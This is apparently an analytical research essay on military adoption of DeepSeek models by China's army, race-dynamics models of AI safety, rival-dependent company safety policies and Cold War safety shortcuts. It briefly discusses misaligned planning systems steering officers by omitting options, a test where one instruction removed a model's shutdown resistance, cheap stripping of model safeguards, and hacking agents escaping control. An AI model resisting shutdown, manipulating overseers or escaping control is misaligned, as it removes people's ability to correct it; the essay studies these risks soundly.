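The targeting tenders that Probasco and colleagues found are mostly for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few are for assessing the damage afterwards. Hardly any are for the steps in between, choosing a weapon and firing it. These tenders predate most of the PLA's interest in DeepSeek and cover many kinds of AI, so they are better evidence of how the PLA divides work between people and machines than of how it uses language models.

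A system that only advises can still have a lot of influence. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claim that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. The planners would spend only about 17 seconds on each scenario, so these assessments can't be detailed plans. But an officer who spent one minute checking each result would still need about a week of nonstop work. In practice, he would see a summary or a few recommended options, and a system with unintended aims could influence him by leaving options out.

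Probasco and colleagues describe a tender for the simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft across more than 200 miles. A commander could approve such a mission but could hardly approve each aircraft's movements. Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human intervention.

Military researchers have also used American models to build smaller ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports this from a review of more than 80 papers and patents. According to *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ* (Головне в Україні), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, one military university shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then navigate and help select targets without a communications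 link. An operator can't approve the drone's actions once the link is lost, so any human decision has to come before then.

A small image model on a drone might kill the wrong people, but it cannot make the long, deceptive plans that loss of control would require. DeepSeek's large models are more broadly capable, but nearly all their documented military work is advice or paperwork. Giving a general model the authority to act would be more dangerous. The tenders for commanding unmanned vehicles and for building agents on a military network suggest a move toward this, though neither system is known to be in service.

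The models the army receives will also be older than DeepSeek's newest. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier at release, and a contractor that took six months to install it would deliver a model about 14 months behind. Some of these models are weaker still. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia processors for research with "DeepSeek-70B", which was probably a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

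### Why access can make up for skill

An agent on an ordinary server has to break into everything it wants to control. An army may give the same agent accounts, maps of the network and permission to issue commands. As with self-replication, the chance of completing *k* independent steps is *s*<sup>*k*</sup>, but if the system's owners have already completed *g* of the steps for it, the chance rises to

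$$s^{k-g}$$

Suppose a strong system succeeds at each of five steps 60% of the time. It completes all five about 8% of the time. A weaker system that succeeds at each step 30% of the time completes all five about once in 400 attempts. If its owners have already completed three of the steps for it, its chance rises to 9%, slightly above the stronger system's. The numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the example shows how a trailing developer's model could be as dangerous as a leader's without being as capable.

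A planning system that exaggerated a threat, through misalignment or ordinary error, could help start a war even if its operators could still switch it off. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on such systems could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

Isolated networks reduce some of this risk, because a model without internet access can't easily copy itself to a rented server abroad. But isolation also keeps out the model's developer, who might otherwise notice strange behaviour or send a correction. It also does little to protect the military systems on the same network.

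Secrecy also makes military versions harder to test. Anyone can examine DeepSeek's published weights, as CAISI did with V4 Pro, but outsiders can't examine a contractor's adapted version, its instructions or its tools, all of which can change the model's behaviour a great deal. In Fangcun AI's tests, a single instruction almost eliminated V4.1 Flash's resistance to shutdown, and nobody outside the army would know whether a military version had such an instruction.

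The companies doing this work may also have little experience of testing for misalignment. Cheung and Lau found that private firms won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 AI contracts, more than either of the other two groups, although state-owned firms still led the market. Two-thirds of the suppliers from outside the traditional industry were founded after 2010. Even a careful company has little time to look for hidden faults if it must deliver a working system in three to six months.

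An army also has a reason to remove a model's refusals, since it wants help with attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Removing safeguards mainly makes misuse easier, since a model can comply with harmful requests without having hostile aims of its own, as the emergent misalignment experiments showed.

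### What differs from American military use

The American armed forces want many of the same things. They use the Maven Smart System to support decisions, and Reuters reported that they aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

The larger difference is that developers of closed models can set conditions on their use and withhold new versions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose leading models are closed. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in response. American pressure to deploy can evidently be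 strong too, but Anthropic was at least able to object in public.

DeepSeek can't withdraw weights that the PLA has already downloaded, and there is no sign that it objects to how the PLA uses them. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military, and the company did not respond to Reuters' questions. American frontier models are more capable, so a misaligned one would be more dangerous than a misaligned DeepSeek model given the same authority. The PLA adds most to the risk where it gives its models more authority or tests them less, but the public evidence doesn't establish how often it does either.

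### Reasons to expect caution

China's ruling party depends on its army's obedience, so it has good reason to fear weapons that might not follow orders. Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed to keeping weapons under human control, according to Reuters. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden also agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These commitments would still allow many military uses of AI. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China listed the basic features of the weapons it was concerned about, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would lack that feature. Neither commitment would clearly cover a planning system or a hacking agent, because these are not weapons in the usual sense.

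Chinese military researchers' criticisms are more specific. Cheung and Lau cite some who found that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes produced "over-aggressive target assignments", and others who feared that reasoning nobody could inspect would weaken human oversight. Some complained that tests had used too few cases. Institutions that support DeepSeek still want it to pass military-grade verification and to preserve human authority. The researchers describe V3 as more compact than R1, although DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the full versions are the same size. They may have been comparing other versions.

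Much of the caution, however, concerns leaks and sabotage. Supporters of wide deployment propose verification, watermark tracing and stronger login checks, which would help keep out spies and altered software. These measures would do little about a genuine copy of a model that had learned harmful behaviour in training. Similarly, the Ukrainian summary describes a military unit that considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. The unit had GPT-3.5 write summaries of computer code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for its own network. It was protecting its secrets, but it could still have trusted the new model too much.

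Distrust can also speed up deployment. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA is interested in decision-support systems partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement. Leaders who doubt their officers might keep the final decision for themselves but still let a machine select the information they see. They might also prefer a machine's advice to an officer's, especially if the machine seems to have no political loyalties.

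The evidence for caution comes mostly from official statements and journal articles, while the evidence for haste comes mostly from tenders. Neither shows what commanders do. Cheung and Lau call the adoption of DeepSeek "nascent", which is consistent with both a careful army and one still waiting for its contractors. Caution will probably do more to keep machines from controlling nuclear and other lethal weapons than to slow the spread of planning and hacking tools. An army is most likely to use a general-purpose model for planning and hacking, and a hacking agent would already have many of the skills it needed to escape.

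## Two models of whether the side that is behind takes more risk

Tenders can't show whether an army takes more risk when it is behind than it would if it were ahead. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models of technology races, in which each side chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Two of these models give different answers, mainly because in one only the winner can cause a disaster, while in the other either side can.

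Both models use a quantity called enmity, *e*, which measures how bad a player considers a rival's victory relative to a shared disaster. A player with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as the disaster.

### When only the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the older model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

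Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Letting the leader win is at least as good for the follower if (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or

$$s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

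The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. At an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.125 and an 87.5% chance. With a lead of 0.1, halving enmity to 0.4 would double the safety level to 0.25.

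The follower is even less careful than the leader. When the leader is ahead by 0.4, the follower would choose a safety level of about 0.1. But the follower loses the race, so in the model it endangers the world only by making the leader hurry. In the formula for total risk, Armstrong and colleagues set *p*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub> to zero for everyone except the winner. This assumes what the frontier-only argument is supposed to prove, so their model can't be evidence that trailing developers are harmless.

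In this version, only the team in second place puts pressure on the leader. A Chinese company eight months behind would have no effect on OpenAI's safety as long as another American company was closer. Additional teams still raise the risk on average, because they make it more likely that a team is close behind the leader.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, and there are *n* teams, it chooses

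$$s(x) = \frac{x}{e(n-1)+1}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore choose less safety. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a team with a capability of 0.18 chooses 0.1. The strong team will probably win anyway, so it gains little by cutting corners and would usually suffer the consequences. But the stronger team always wins in this version too, and a reckless weak team can cause a disaster only if its rivals are weaker still.

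The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 59% | 79% |

These percentages are not useful as forecasts because they depend on the assumed range of capabilities. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4 instead, skill would matter more than corner-cutting, and the two-team figures would fall to 0%, 7% and 19%.

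### When either side can cause a disaster

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents a model in which the follower can cause a disaster too. Two states compete over many rounds for a military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level after every round.

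In each round, a state can wait or deploy some version of the technology. Full implementation means deploying the most capable version its knowledge allows, which it doesn't yet understand well. Partial implementation means deploying a less capable version that it understands better, so the risk of disaster is lower. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy in the same round, the one with the more capable version goes first, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally capable. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster.

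When the leader is at level 2 and the follower is at level 1, both can deploy the level-1 version. This is the cautious choice for the leader, but it is the most advanced technology the follower has, and the follower is much more likely to get it wrong.

The paper's Proposition 2 compares this race with one in which the follower has caught up to level 2. Let *P* be the chance that an attempt with the level-1 version ends the race, whether through victory or disaster, and let δ<sub>1</sub> be the disaster risk of partial implementation. There is then a threshold τ such that:

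- if *eP* is above τ, the race is more dangerous when one side is behind than when they are tied;
- if *eP* is between 2δ<sub>1</sub> and τ, the tied race is more dangerous;
- if *eP* is 2δ<sub>1</sub> or less, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases where partial implementation is safe enough, full implementation is moderately dangerous, and learning is either very slow or very fast. A follower is dangerous only if it is both hostile and fairly capable, because one with little hostility has no reason to gamble and one whose technology hardly works has no real chance of winning.

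### How a gamble raises the risk from 7% to 43%

To illustrate the proposition, Stafford and colleagues use a disaster risk per attempt of 0.11 for full implementation and 0.01 for partial implementation. The arithmetic below uses those two numbers but is not from their paper. It assumes that neither side learns anything further, that the leader deploys cautiously in every round, and that each attempt has a 0.14 chance of ending the race.

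| Outcome of one attempt | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Victory | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Harmless failure | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If both deploy, each is equally likely to make the attempt that ends the race. The total chance of disaster is

$$\frac{0.11 + 0.01}{0.14 + 0.14} = \frac{0.12}{0.28} \approx 43\%$$

If the follower waits, only the leader makes attempts, and the chance is about 7% (0.01/0.14). If the follower has caught up and both deploy cautiously, the chance is also about 7% (0.02/0.28).

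The follower's expected loss is (0.12 + 0.13*e*)/0.28 if it gambles and (0.01 + 0.13*e*)/0.14 if it waits. Gambling is better for it if

$$0.12 + 0.13e < 0.02 + 0.26e$$

which requires *e* to be above 0.10/0.13, or about 0.77.

A follower that gambles wins only 11% of the time and causes a disaster 39% of the time, but it also cuts the leader's chance of victory from 93% to 46%. A follower with high enough enmity toward the leader cares more about preventing the leader's victory than about its own chance of winning. The follower's attempts cause 11 of every 12 disasters, so in this example the risk is not confined to the frontier developer, even though the leader is ahead throughout.

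The result is sensitive to how well the follower's technology works.

| Chance that an attempt ends the race | Enmity above which the follower gambles | Disaster risk if it gambles | Disaster risk if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.91 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.13 | 0.83 | 46% | 8% |
| 0.14 | 0.77 | 43% | 7% |

If the chance were only 0.11, the follower's attempts could end the race only in disaster, so no follower with an enmity below 1 would gamble.

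The leader could respond to a gambling follower by deploying its own most advanced version, which would let it go first. With the paper's figures, this would raise the total chance of disaster to 54% and leave the leader worse off, so it stays cautious. Stafford and colleagues find that with other figures, the leader also takes more risk.

### Safety improvements and catching up

Making the follower's technology safer can raise the total risk. Suppose enmity is 0.7, so the follower in the example waits and the total risk is 7%. If safety research then reduces the follower's risk per attempt from 0.11 to 0.09, the enmity needed for it to gamble falls to 0.62. The follower starts deploying, and the total risk rises to 36%. The risk would return to 7% only if the follower became as safe as the leader.

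Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation. It is less of a problem when enmity is high, because the follower is already taking large risks and any improvement in safety helps. At an enmity of 0.9, the same research would reduce the total risk from 43% to 36%. Sharing safety methods with a hostile state is therefore most useful if that state would deploy its AI anyway, and could increase the risk if the state is holding back for fear of an accident.

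In this model, catching up makes a follower safer because the knowledge that makes it more capable also makes it safer. But distillation and open weights can give a follower capability without that knowledge. T-Tech got the capability of Alibaba's Qwen models without Alibaba's training records. A developer that caught up this way might be no safer than before, because it could have level-2 technology with only level-1 understanding. The model doesn't allow for that combination.

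### Luck, information and the loser's safety

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the older model by adding luck. Let *k* be a state's capability minus its safety. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left[-m(k_i - k_j)\right]}$$

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 88% if *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' rule that the top score always wins is the limit as *m* grows without bound. At lower values of *m*, a careless follower sometimes wins by luck and can then cause a disaster itself.

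More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. Information about capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because rivals that learn they are far apart can relax, while those that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners. In the main example in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper, where enmity is 0.9, making capabilities public adds risk if *m* is above about 6 and reduces it if *m* is lower.

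Companies that publish open weights are fairly close to the public case, since outsiders can measure their lag to within a few months. Armies are closer to the private case, and a government that overestimates a rival's secret progress may take unnecessary risks. Albert Einstein, who had helped persuade the American government to build an atomic bomb, later wrote that he would not have done so if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

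Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's progress, the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that a state may speed up when it thinks it is behind. But the evidence is about the number of missiles built, not safety measures given up, so it only weakly supports a model of corner-cutting.

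Another of their extensions matters more for trailing developers. It lets the loser's safety, as well as the winner's, affect the chance of disaster, as it would if both sides tested dangerous systems along the way. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because its precautions slow only itself while its rival gets part of the benefit. If neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' safety counts equally, each chooses 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's counted, as long as neither level reaches the maximum. Treating the loser as harmless therefore leaves out the loser's accidents and makes the leader look more careful than it would be.

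### Weightlifters who are just behind

Nobody can run these races as experiments, but athletes face a similar choice. Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so researchers can measure the risk they intended to take separately from how well they performed. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the same athlete at different points in the same competition to separate the effect of rank from differences in ability.

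Athletes took the most risk in sixth place, where they announced at least 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first place, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Further down the ranking they became more cautious, and below 17th place they took no more risk than leaders did. There was also a clear jump in risk-taking between third place and fourth, the first place without a medal.

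This pattern fits the follower in Stafford and colleagues' model, who gambles only with a reasonable chance of success. It fits less well with the private-information version of the older model, in which the weakest team takes the most risk, but that comparison is imperfect because weightlifters can see the rankings and the teams in that model can't. Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes were more likely to fail at a given weight when they were near the top, probably because of pressure. If developers react the same way, a close rival could make the leader more prone to mistakes even if the leader's safety policy stayed the same.

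A failed lift harms only the lifter, whereas a misaligned AI could harm everyone. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Stafford and colleagues found a similar pattern when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. A bigger problem is that the effect doesn't always appear in other competitions. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* describes a natural experiment in which professional teams that started at a disadvantage did not take the extra risks that theory predicts. Governments also resemble athletes much less than sports teams do.

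### Company policies that depend on rivals

Leading AI companies have adopted rules that resemble the older model's response to pressure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. It found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly considered rivals' AI models when assessing their own.

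OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's May 2025 policy went further in one respect, because its exception could apply when a rival was only "on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. Its original 2023 policy had allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with government.

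The companies argue that if a dangerous model is already available, a second one adds little risk. This is somewhat convincing for misuse, because a terrorist needs only one unprotected model, though Williams and colleagues point out that the terrorist might not know which model is unprotected or might benefit from using two. The argument is much less convincing for loss of control, because every poorly controlled system is another chance for something to go wrong, as in the formula for total risk.

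These clauses also let trailing developers lower the leader's standards without overtaking it. OpenAI's danger levels are broad categories, so a trailing model that had only just reached the "High" level could count as a comparison for a stronger OpenAI model at the same level. The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst uses of this, but OpenAI would itself judge whether it had met the condition.

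In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more basic promise, which was to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relied instead on a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. It included an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

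Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

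This is good evidence that rivals affect what a leading company is willing to promise. It is weaker evidence about trailing developers, because Anthropic's closest competitors are other American frontier companies. Promises also differ from decisions about a particular AI system. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 despite having close rivals, which the older of the two models would not lead us to expect.

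### When winning doesn't end the race

In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower can cause a disaster, but only until someone wins. This makes sense if the winner becomes powerful enough to stop everyone else. In the formula for total risk, winning would make defences against trailing developers perfect (*d* = 0). So far, no developer's lead in AI has stopped others from building it.

Suppose that, in the worked example, the follower kept going after the leader won, so that each side tried until it succeeded or caused a disaster. The leader would avoid a disaster 93% of the time and the follower only 21% of the time, so the risk of at least one disaster would be about 80%. This exaggerates the danger, since a real follower would learn from the leader's success and the world would have time to prepare. But much of the safety in the original example comes from assuming that the leader's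 victory ends the race.

Stafford and colleagues also report the lowest risk consistent with rational play. When several outcomes are possible, they assume that the states settle on the safest one, which two governments that distrust each other might not manage to do.

### Whether leaders of states believe in the disaster

Both models assume that every player knows how likely a disaster is and would rather lose than have one happen. Neither covers an enmity above 1, where a leader would prefer a shared disaster to a rival's victory. Few leaders would knowingly choose that, but a leader who doesn't believe the disaster could happen can behave in much the same way.

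In the worked example, a follower that judges the disaster risks correctly gambles when enmity is above 0.77. If it thinks all the risks are half their true size, it gambles above 0.37, and if it thinks they are a quarter of their true size, above 0.18. The true chance of disaster is 43% in each case. A sceptical government could therefore be as dangerous as a much more hostile one that judges the risks correctly.

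In the older model, a follower's disbelief matters far less than in the newer one. The follower cannot reduce its safety below zero, so a leader whose safety level equals its lead can't lose even to a completely reckless rival. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the follower's disbelief lowers the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%. In the newer model, disbelief can raise it from 7% to 43%. If governments are likely to be sceptical about loss of control, it therefore matters a lot whether trailing developers can cause a disaster themselves.

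There is little evidence about what leaders believe. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", which suggests that he saw a large prize, but we can't tell from this whether he feared an accident. The agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons suggests that both took at least one kind of AI disaster seriously. But leaders have understood the danger of nuclear weapons for decades, and an AI that escapes its developer's control is less familiar to them.

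Even leaders who believe a disaster is possible may accept the risk. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, and although some scientists remained uneasy, the United States went ahead with the first test in 1945. President Eisenhower later gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that a foolish act by a subordinate could start a nuclear war.

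Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may be more careful than autocracies, because they tend to do more to avoid casualties in war. Their model predicts that a democracy would still cut back on safety when racing an autocracy. Both of the American decisions above fit that prediction, since the rival was a dictatorship each time, but two cases chosen after the fact are weak evidence for it. The safety shortcuts that both superpowers took with submarines and spacecraft are better evidence of how governments behave when they fall behind.

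## Soviet and American safety shortcuts in the submarine and space races

In GovAI's race model, a follower gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand if it is hostile enough and has a reasonable chance of winning. The Cold War allows a rough test of this. Around 1960 the Soviet Union trailed the United States in nuclear submarines and usable long-range missiles, but it led in human spaceflight until about 1965, when it began to fall behind. If being behind makes a state careless, each country should have taken more risks when it trailed than when it led.

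### K-19

In the late 1950s the US Navy was preparing submarines that could fire nuclear missiles underwater. Soviet missile submarines ran on diesel, had to surface to fire, and carried missiles with a range of only 300 nautical miles. K-19, the first Soviet nuclear-powered submarine to carry ballistic missiles, was part of the Soviet effort to catch up, according to *The Widowmaker*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency's Cryptologic Almanac.

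Shipbuilders laid K-19's keel in October 1958, and the Soviet navy commissioned the boat 25 months later. The US Navy commissioned its first missile submarine, *George Washington*, two years after ordering it, so K-19's fast construction doesn't prove carelessness. The faults found before K-19's first cruise are better evidence of it. War History Online's *The Soviet ‘Hiroshima’ Submarine That Inspired Harrison Ford’s ‘K-19’* reports a bent reactor control rod, flooding during sea trials and a rubber coating that came off the hull. In February 1961 one of the two reactors lost pressure, and nobody could explain why. We Are The Mighty's *This cursed Soviet submarine nearly caused a nuclear disaster* reports that the captain, Nikolai Zateyev, called the boat unfit for service and blamed the rush to catch up with the Americans.

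On 4 July 1961, during an exercise in the North Atlantic, a pipe burst in the cooling system of one of the Soviet submarine K-19's reactors, where nobody could reach it. Crew members worked in intense radiation to build an improvised cooling system. Another Soviet submarine picked up K-19's distress signal and took off the crew.

K-19 had no backup cooling system. The National Interest's *Russia's K-19* attributes this to the submarine's hasty launch, and other accounts add that the design included a backup that the builders never installed. The historian Taylor Downing, quoted in InsideHook's *The USSR's First Nuclear Submarine Was Actually A Disaster*, also thinks the builders worked too quickly because the Soviet Union was trying to catch up. Haste is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is more the judgement of the captain and later writers than any published order to omit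 the backup to save time.

Cryptologic Almanac reports eight dead and about two dozen injured. A common count of 22 dead includes men who died over the next two years, and it isn't clear how many of them died from radiation. Cryptologic Almanac also puts the leak at about 5 roentgens an hour, but the level in the reactor compartment must have been far higher. At 5 roentgens an hour, the men who died soon afterwards would have needed more than three days to receive around 400 roentgens, a dose that kills about half the people exposed to it.

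### Thresher and the two navies' records

America's worst submarine disaster happened while the country was ahead in the submarine race. USS *Thresher* was the first of a new class and, according to the U.S. Navy, the most technically advanced ship in the world. It sank during a deep-diving test on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. DVIDS, the American military's media service, reports that a seawater pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room.

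*Thresher* had just spent months in a shipyard. The yard had used ultrasound to check 145 of the boat's brazed pipe joints, and about 14% fell below the required standard. If the others were similar, more than 400 of the boat's roughly 3,000 joints were substandard, but the yard did not check the rest before the boat went to sea. Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of the Navy's reactors, told the court of inquiry that the procedure for the boat's first deep dives in 1961 had been unsafe. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he got it changed to allow more time and more testing. None of this evidence suggests that the Navy skipped checks because it feared losing to the Soviet Union.

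The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive and later in 1963 set up SUBSAFE, a certification programme for the parts that keep the sea out. Before a boat can dive, its builders must document the design, materials, fabrication and testing of those parts. 19FortyFive reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat accidents between 1915 and 1963 and has lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine since.

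That comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect. The 16 include boats such as S-51 and S-4, which, according to the U.S. Navy, sank in the 1920s after other ships rammed them. Better pipes would not have prevented those losses. Between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, but it has lost only one, *Scorpion*, in 1968. The Navy had postponed *Scorpion*'s full SUBSAFE work to get the boat back into service sooner, although nobody has established why it sank.

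Losses at sea don't support the idea that the trailing navy was more dangerous. These are the nuclear submarines that sank during the Cold War and were never recovered for further service.

| Submarine | Navy | Year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresher | American | 1963 | 129 |
| Scorpion | American | 1968 | 99 |
| K-8 | Soviet | 1970 | 52 |
| K-219 | Soviet | 1986 | at least 4 |
| Komsomolets | Soviet | 1989 | 42 |

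The Soviet Union had a far worse reactor record than the United States, although more than twice as many Americans as Soviets died in these sinkings. After K-19, serious reactor accidents happened on K-11 in 1965, K-27 in 1968, K-320 in 1970, K-64 in 1972 and K-431 in 1985. The US Navy has reported no reactor accident on any of its submarines, though the United States built fewer nuclear submarines than the Soviet Union.

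Two of the Soviet accidents are hard to blame on the race. Workers on K-11 broke the operating instructions while lifting the reactor's cover, then carried on refuelling after a first accident and caused a second. K-431 was 20 years old when its reactor exploded during refuelling and killed ten people. By then the Soviet nuclear fleet was larger than the American one, so the original reason for hurrying had long gone, but unsafe practices had continued.

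*Thresher* also gives some idea of what a strong regulator can do, because the same navy, in the same race, applied very different safety standards to different parts of the submarine. Rickover's office had unusual authority over American reactors and used it to enforce strict standards, but no comparable office oversaw the pipework elsewhere in the boat. The reactor probably shut down automatically after the flooding began, which left *Thresher* without its main power, but the first failure was most likely in the less strictly supervised pipework.

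Both countries also contaminated the land around their early plutonium plants. The Soviet Union was behind in the race for the bomb when it opened its Mayak plant in 1948. Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak released nearly 3 million curies of radioactive waste into the Techa river, from which villagers drank. In 1957 a waste tank there lost its cooling and exploded. The American plant at Hanford released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it by the end of 1947, when the Soviet Union still had no plutonium plant. In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released several thousand more curies, partly to practise detecting Soviet production. Mayak did more lasting harm, but Hanford's operators took large risks with other people's health while their country was ahead.

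### The Nedelin disaster

The Soviet Union fired the first intercontinental missile, the R-7, in 1957, but it was a poor weapon and the country could deploy very few. In 1960, Soviet hopes of matching the Americans depended on a new missile, the R-16, which Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* describes as an answer to the American Atlas. A few days before the R-16's first launch, Nikita Khrushchev told the United Nations that his country was turning out rockets "like sausages from a machine". *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), a history of the Soviet space programme, points out that this was false for intercontinental missiles.

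Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, was in charge of the launch. On 23 October a propellant leak delayed it by a day. Technicians normally drain a missile before working on it, but the launch commission ordered them to repair this one with its tanks full of toxic, highly reactive fuel. About 200 people were near the pad on the evening of 24 October. When someone suggested that Nedelin should leave, he reportedly asked, "What's there to be afraid of?" Half an hour before the planned launch, a false command started the second stage's engine, which ignited the fuel in the first stage below it. The control system had no circuit to block such a command.

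Siddiqi puts the death toll at 126, and other estimates range from 92 to 165. Nedelin died, while the missile's designer, Mikhail Yangel, survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke. Until 1989, the Soviet government claimed that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

The disaster's link to the race is weaker than it looks. Work on the R-16 was ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961 when Nedelin demanded one by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution. *Nedelin Disaster*, on the website Aerospaceweb, says that Yangel reluctantly agreed to deliver the missile early, but that both he and Nedelin hoped to please Khrushchev. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the main cause was flawed safety management, shaped by cultural and political values. The country's need for a usable missile explains why the R-16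 mattered so much, but not why a delay of a few days to drain the tanks was unacceptable in a programme that was months early.

### Vostok and Mercury

The Soviet Union was narrowly ahead in crewed spaceflight. Sergei Korolev, its chief spacecraft designer, thought it imperative to put a man in orbit aboard Vostok before the Americans could send one on even a short flight above the atmosphere in Mercury. In June 1960 a government plan called for Vostok's tests to be finished that year, and in October the Communist Party's leadership approved a crewed flight for December in a decree that called it "a task of great importance". The connection between this timetable and NASA's expected launch in January 1961 is Siddiqi's, though the dates fit his explanation well.

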